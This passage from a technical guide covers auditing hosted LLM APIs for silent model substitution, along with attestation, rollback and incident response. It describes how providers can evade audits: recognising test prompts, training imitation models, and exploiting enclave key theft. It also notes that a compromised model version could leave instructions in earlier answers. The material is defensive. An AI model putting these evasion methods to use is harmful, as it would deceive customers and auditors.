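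Researchers monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable. When they asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway service, returned the probabilities the test needs.

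*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that removes that requirement. At a temperature of zero, a model normally gives the same first word every time, but for some prompts two words are almost exactly tied and the model alternates between them. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, and the model then always gives the same word. The test finds five such prompts and sends each one three times per check.

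If two words are exactly tied, an unchanged model has a 25% chance of giving the same word three times, and about a 0.1% chance (0.25⁵) of doing so for all five prompts. The researchers also required a change to last at least four days. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight.

Both methods look for a change that affects every request. A dishonest provider could save money less visibly by sending only one request in ten to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this. The auditor runs the advertised model locally and measures how unlikely it would be to produce each of the endpoint's answers. Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift these measurements together, so the test first adjusts for them by fitting a temperature to the whole batch. It then counts the answers that are still very unlikely.

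With 200 requests, the test detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. Adapted versions of two older tests, including the one in *Model Equality Testing*, detected none of it in the set-ups where the researchers compared them. At each of 26 honest endpoints, at most 6.9% of audits gave a false alarm. At the worst endpoint, that rate would still be too high for daily use, because a month of daily audits would have an 88% chance of at least one false alarm. The company should repeat an audit before acting on its result.

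The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. In one set-up, the test detected the older release no more than 7% of the time, even when that release answered a quarter of the requests. A provider that keeps some customers on the previous release would therefore have a good chance of going unnoticed.

| Method | What the customer needs | Cost | Reported accuracy | One way to defeat it |
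|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test | A trusted set of answers | Under $1 per audit | Median detection rate of 77.4% | Train a weaker model to imitate the advertised one |
| Log-probability tracking | An endpoint that returns probabilities | $0.14 a year for hourly checks | Ranks a changed model above an unchanged one 91.5% of the time | Refuse requests for one token |
| Tied first words | Text answers only | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | About 90% on the same measure | Hide the first word the model produces |
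| *API-TAIL* | The model's weights and a graphics processor | Under $0.16 per audit, plus computing time | At least 69% detection in 13 of 16 set-ups, at 10% substitution | Substitute the previous release |

The yearly costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. The two hourly methods used different sets of test models, so the small difference in their accuracy doesn't show which is better.

Other tests examine a model's knowledge or its tool use. *KBF* (2026) used questions at the edge of a model's knowledge and found that 7 of 28 reseller endpoints were inconsistent with the official service. *AgentProv* (2026) examined which tools a model calls. It distinguished all 66 pairs among 12 models and raised no false alarms when it compared each model with itself. The support assistant depends on tools, so tests of tool use are particularly relevant to it.

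### How a provider can defeat the tests

A provider that recognises a test can answer it with the genuine model and use a cheaper one for everybody else. A prompt consisting of the letter "x", for example, is easy to recognise. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) includes this behaviour in its threat model. *CertClaim* (2026) measured the effect on its own test, which mixes ordinary coding sessions with separate test questions. When the provider recognised the questions, the test still detected clearly different models, but in one such run the detection rate for a version compressed to 4 bits fell to 15%.

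The provider can also train the cheaper model to imitate the expensive one. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) tried this with three pairs of small, older models in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*. The trained models passed the two-sample test in 23% to 60% of trials, compared with 7% to 43% for the same models without the extra training. Their scores on ordinary tasks stayed close to those of the original cheaper models, so a customer would still have received worse answers.

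The support company can make its tests harder to recognise by writing prompts that resemble customers' questions, changing them regularly and sending them through its gateway with the usual key. As *Real Money, Fake Models* recommends, the company should also keep the raw answers, with the date, model name, response time and token counts, so that it can re-examine them.

The support company buys directly from the model's provider, so an innocent change is more likely than fraud. The company can collect a set of answers on the day it approves the hosted model, run one of the cheap checks every hour and repeat its release tests after an alert. None of these tests can show whether the weights, the provider's system prompt or its hardware changed. The release tests matter more because they measure whether the assistant still works safely.

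### Hardware attestation

Attestation, the signed startup record, doesn't depend on statistics and can also help protect the company's own server. A provider can run the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that the signed record is then meant to prove that the machine ran the code the customer wanted. If that code checks the weights' digest before loading them, the customer also has evidence of which model is running.

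The slowdown is modest. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4% to 8% loss of throughput on NVIDIA's H100 processors, and the loss shrank as the workload grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that attestation added no overhead to running the protected machine. However, the provider has to offer attestation, and the customer has to know which digest to expect. If the provider of a closed model doesn't publish one, the customer can still see when the digest changes.

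Attestation fails if somebody steals the chip's signing key. In October 2025, researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that uses a cheap device placed between a server's memory and its motherboard. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the weakness to the way these chips encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an observer can recognise repeated values and eventually work out secrets. SecurityWeek reports that the stolen keys let an attacker run AI workloads outside the protected area while appearing to use NVIDIA's protection. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix.

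The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. This rules out most outsiders, but the company that owns the server has both. Attestation is therefore more reliable against an intruder or a careless engineer than against a provider determined to cheat. Physical access isn't always necessary, though. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used only software to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their signing keys. A customer who relies on attestation should check which processor model signed the record and reject processor models with known attacks of this kind.

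### Rolling back to version 1

If version 2 misbehaves, the on-call engineer should move traffic back before looking for the cause, which can be hard to confirm. Anthropic investigated one of its other 2025 bugs extensively but still couldn't reproduce it on Sonnet 4, and reversed the change there as a precaution. During the canary, version 1 is still running, so the gateway only has to change its traffic shares. The company should also keep version 1 loaded for some time after the cutover, because starting a server and checking its files takes longer than changing traffic shares.

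A rollback has to restore more than the weights, because version 1 may give bad answers with version 2's chat template, system prompt or guardrail limits. The company should add the approved endpoint settings and tool permissions to each release's test record and sign the record. A rollback then restores everything in it. The company should practise rolling back before the canary begins and repeat a short set of tests afterwards.

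A rollback should not undo every change. If the company patched the inference server during the upgrade, returning to the old server software would bring back the flaw the patch fixed. The company has already run version 1 on the patched server, so it can restore the model without the old software. It must also keep newer access rules and credentials, and check whether anyone has published a vulnerability in version 1's files or template since its approval.

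An attacker may try to cause a rollback to a version with a known weakness, for example by sending requests that produce enough errors to trigger one automatically. A signature check wouldn't stop this, because old signatures stay valid. The head of security should keep a list of banned releases in the same separate account as the approvers' keys. The program that checks files at start-up then blocks any release on the list.

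Undoing one change can also expose another fault. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a bug that sometimes dropped the most likely next token. It removed the workaround in August 2025 because it believed it had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in the same part of the system, and that fault then began to affect users. The support company's release record should therefore list temporary fixes and the purpose of each.

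If a rollback happens in the middle of a conversation, version 1 reads version 2's earlier answers as part of its input. A malicious version 2 could have left instructions in those answers, so after a suspected attack the application should start every conversation afresh. A rollback doesn't recover refunds or messages that version 2 has already sent, but the company can find the affected customers from the gateway's record of which version answered each request.

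### Responding to an attack

If the company suspects an attack, restoring version 1 is only the start:

1. The on-call engineer moves traffic to version 1 and stops the release pipeline. The engineer disconnects version 2's server but leaves it switched on, because a restart would erase any evidence in its memory.
2. The company compares version 1's files and settings with signed copies stored outside the affected systems. If it can't establish that version 1 is clean, staff answer customers until it can.
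3. It revokes every credential that the intruder could have reached, including those of the gateway and pipeline, and only then issues new ones. This may interrupt version 1 for a while.
4. Someone checks the logs for what the intruder did with those credentials, and looks for new accounts, changed access rules and altered settings.
5. Two approvers agree to restart releases. They do so only after confirming that the old credentials no longer work, since LiteLLM and Aqua were both attacked again through credentials they had failed to revoke.

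If the fault turns out to be an accident, the company has lost some time and replaced some keys unnecessarily, but waiting for certainty could give an intruder hours of further access.

### When the old hosted version no longer exists

A customer can't roll back to a hosted model that its provider has withdrawn. Requests that use the old name may still work but go to a different model. On 29 January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Together AI had recorded the change in its public changelog, but an application that used the old name would have received the new model's answers without an error message.

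The support company should therefore subscribe to the provider's notices and record the retirement date of every hosted version it uses. Well before that date, it should put the replacement through the release tests and its own canary. If the provider lets customers choose, requests for a retired version should fail instead of going to a substitute, so that the gateway can handle the failure as the company has planned.

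That plan needs an alternative under the company's control, so that an engineer doesn't have to choose an untested model during an outage. The company can keep enough capacity on its own server to do without the hosted model, though this may slow answers at busy times. It can also test a second provider's model in advance, but this adds another key to protect and another model that can change. If neither is available, the assistant can put customers in a queue for human staff.
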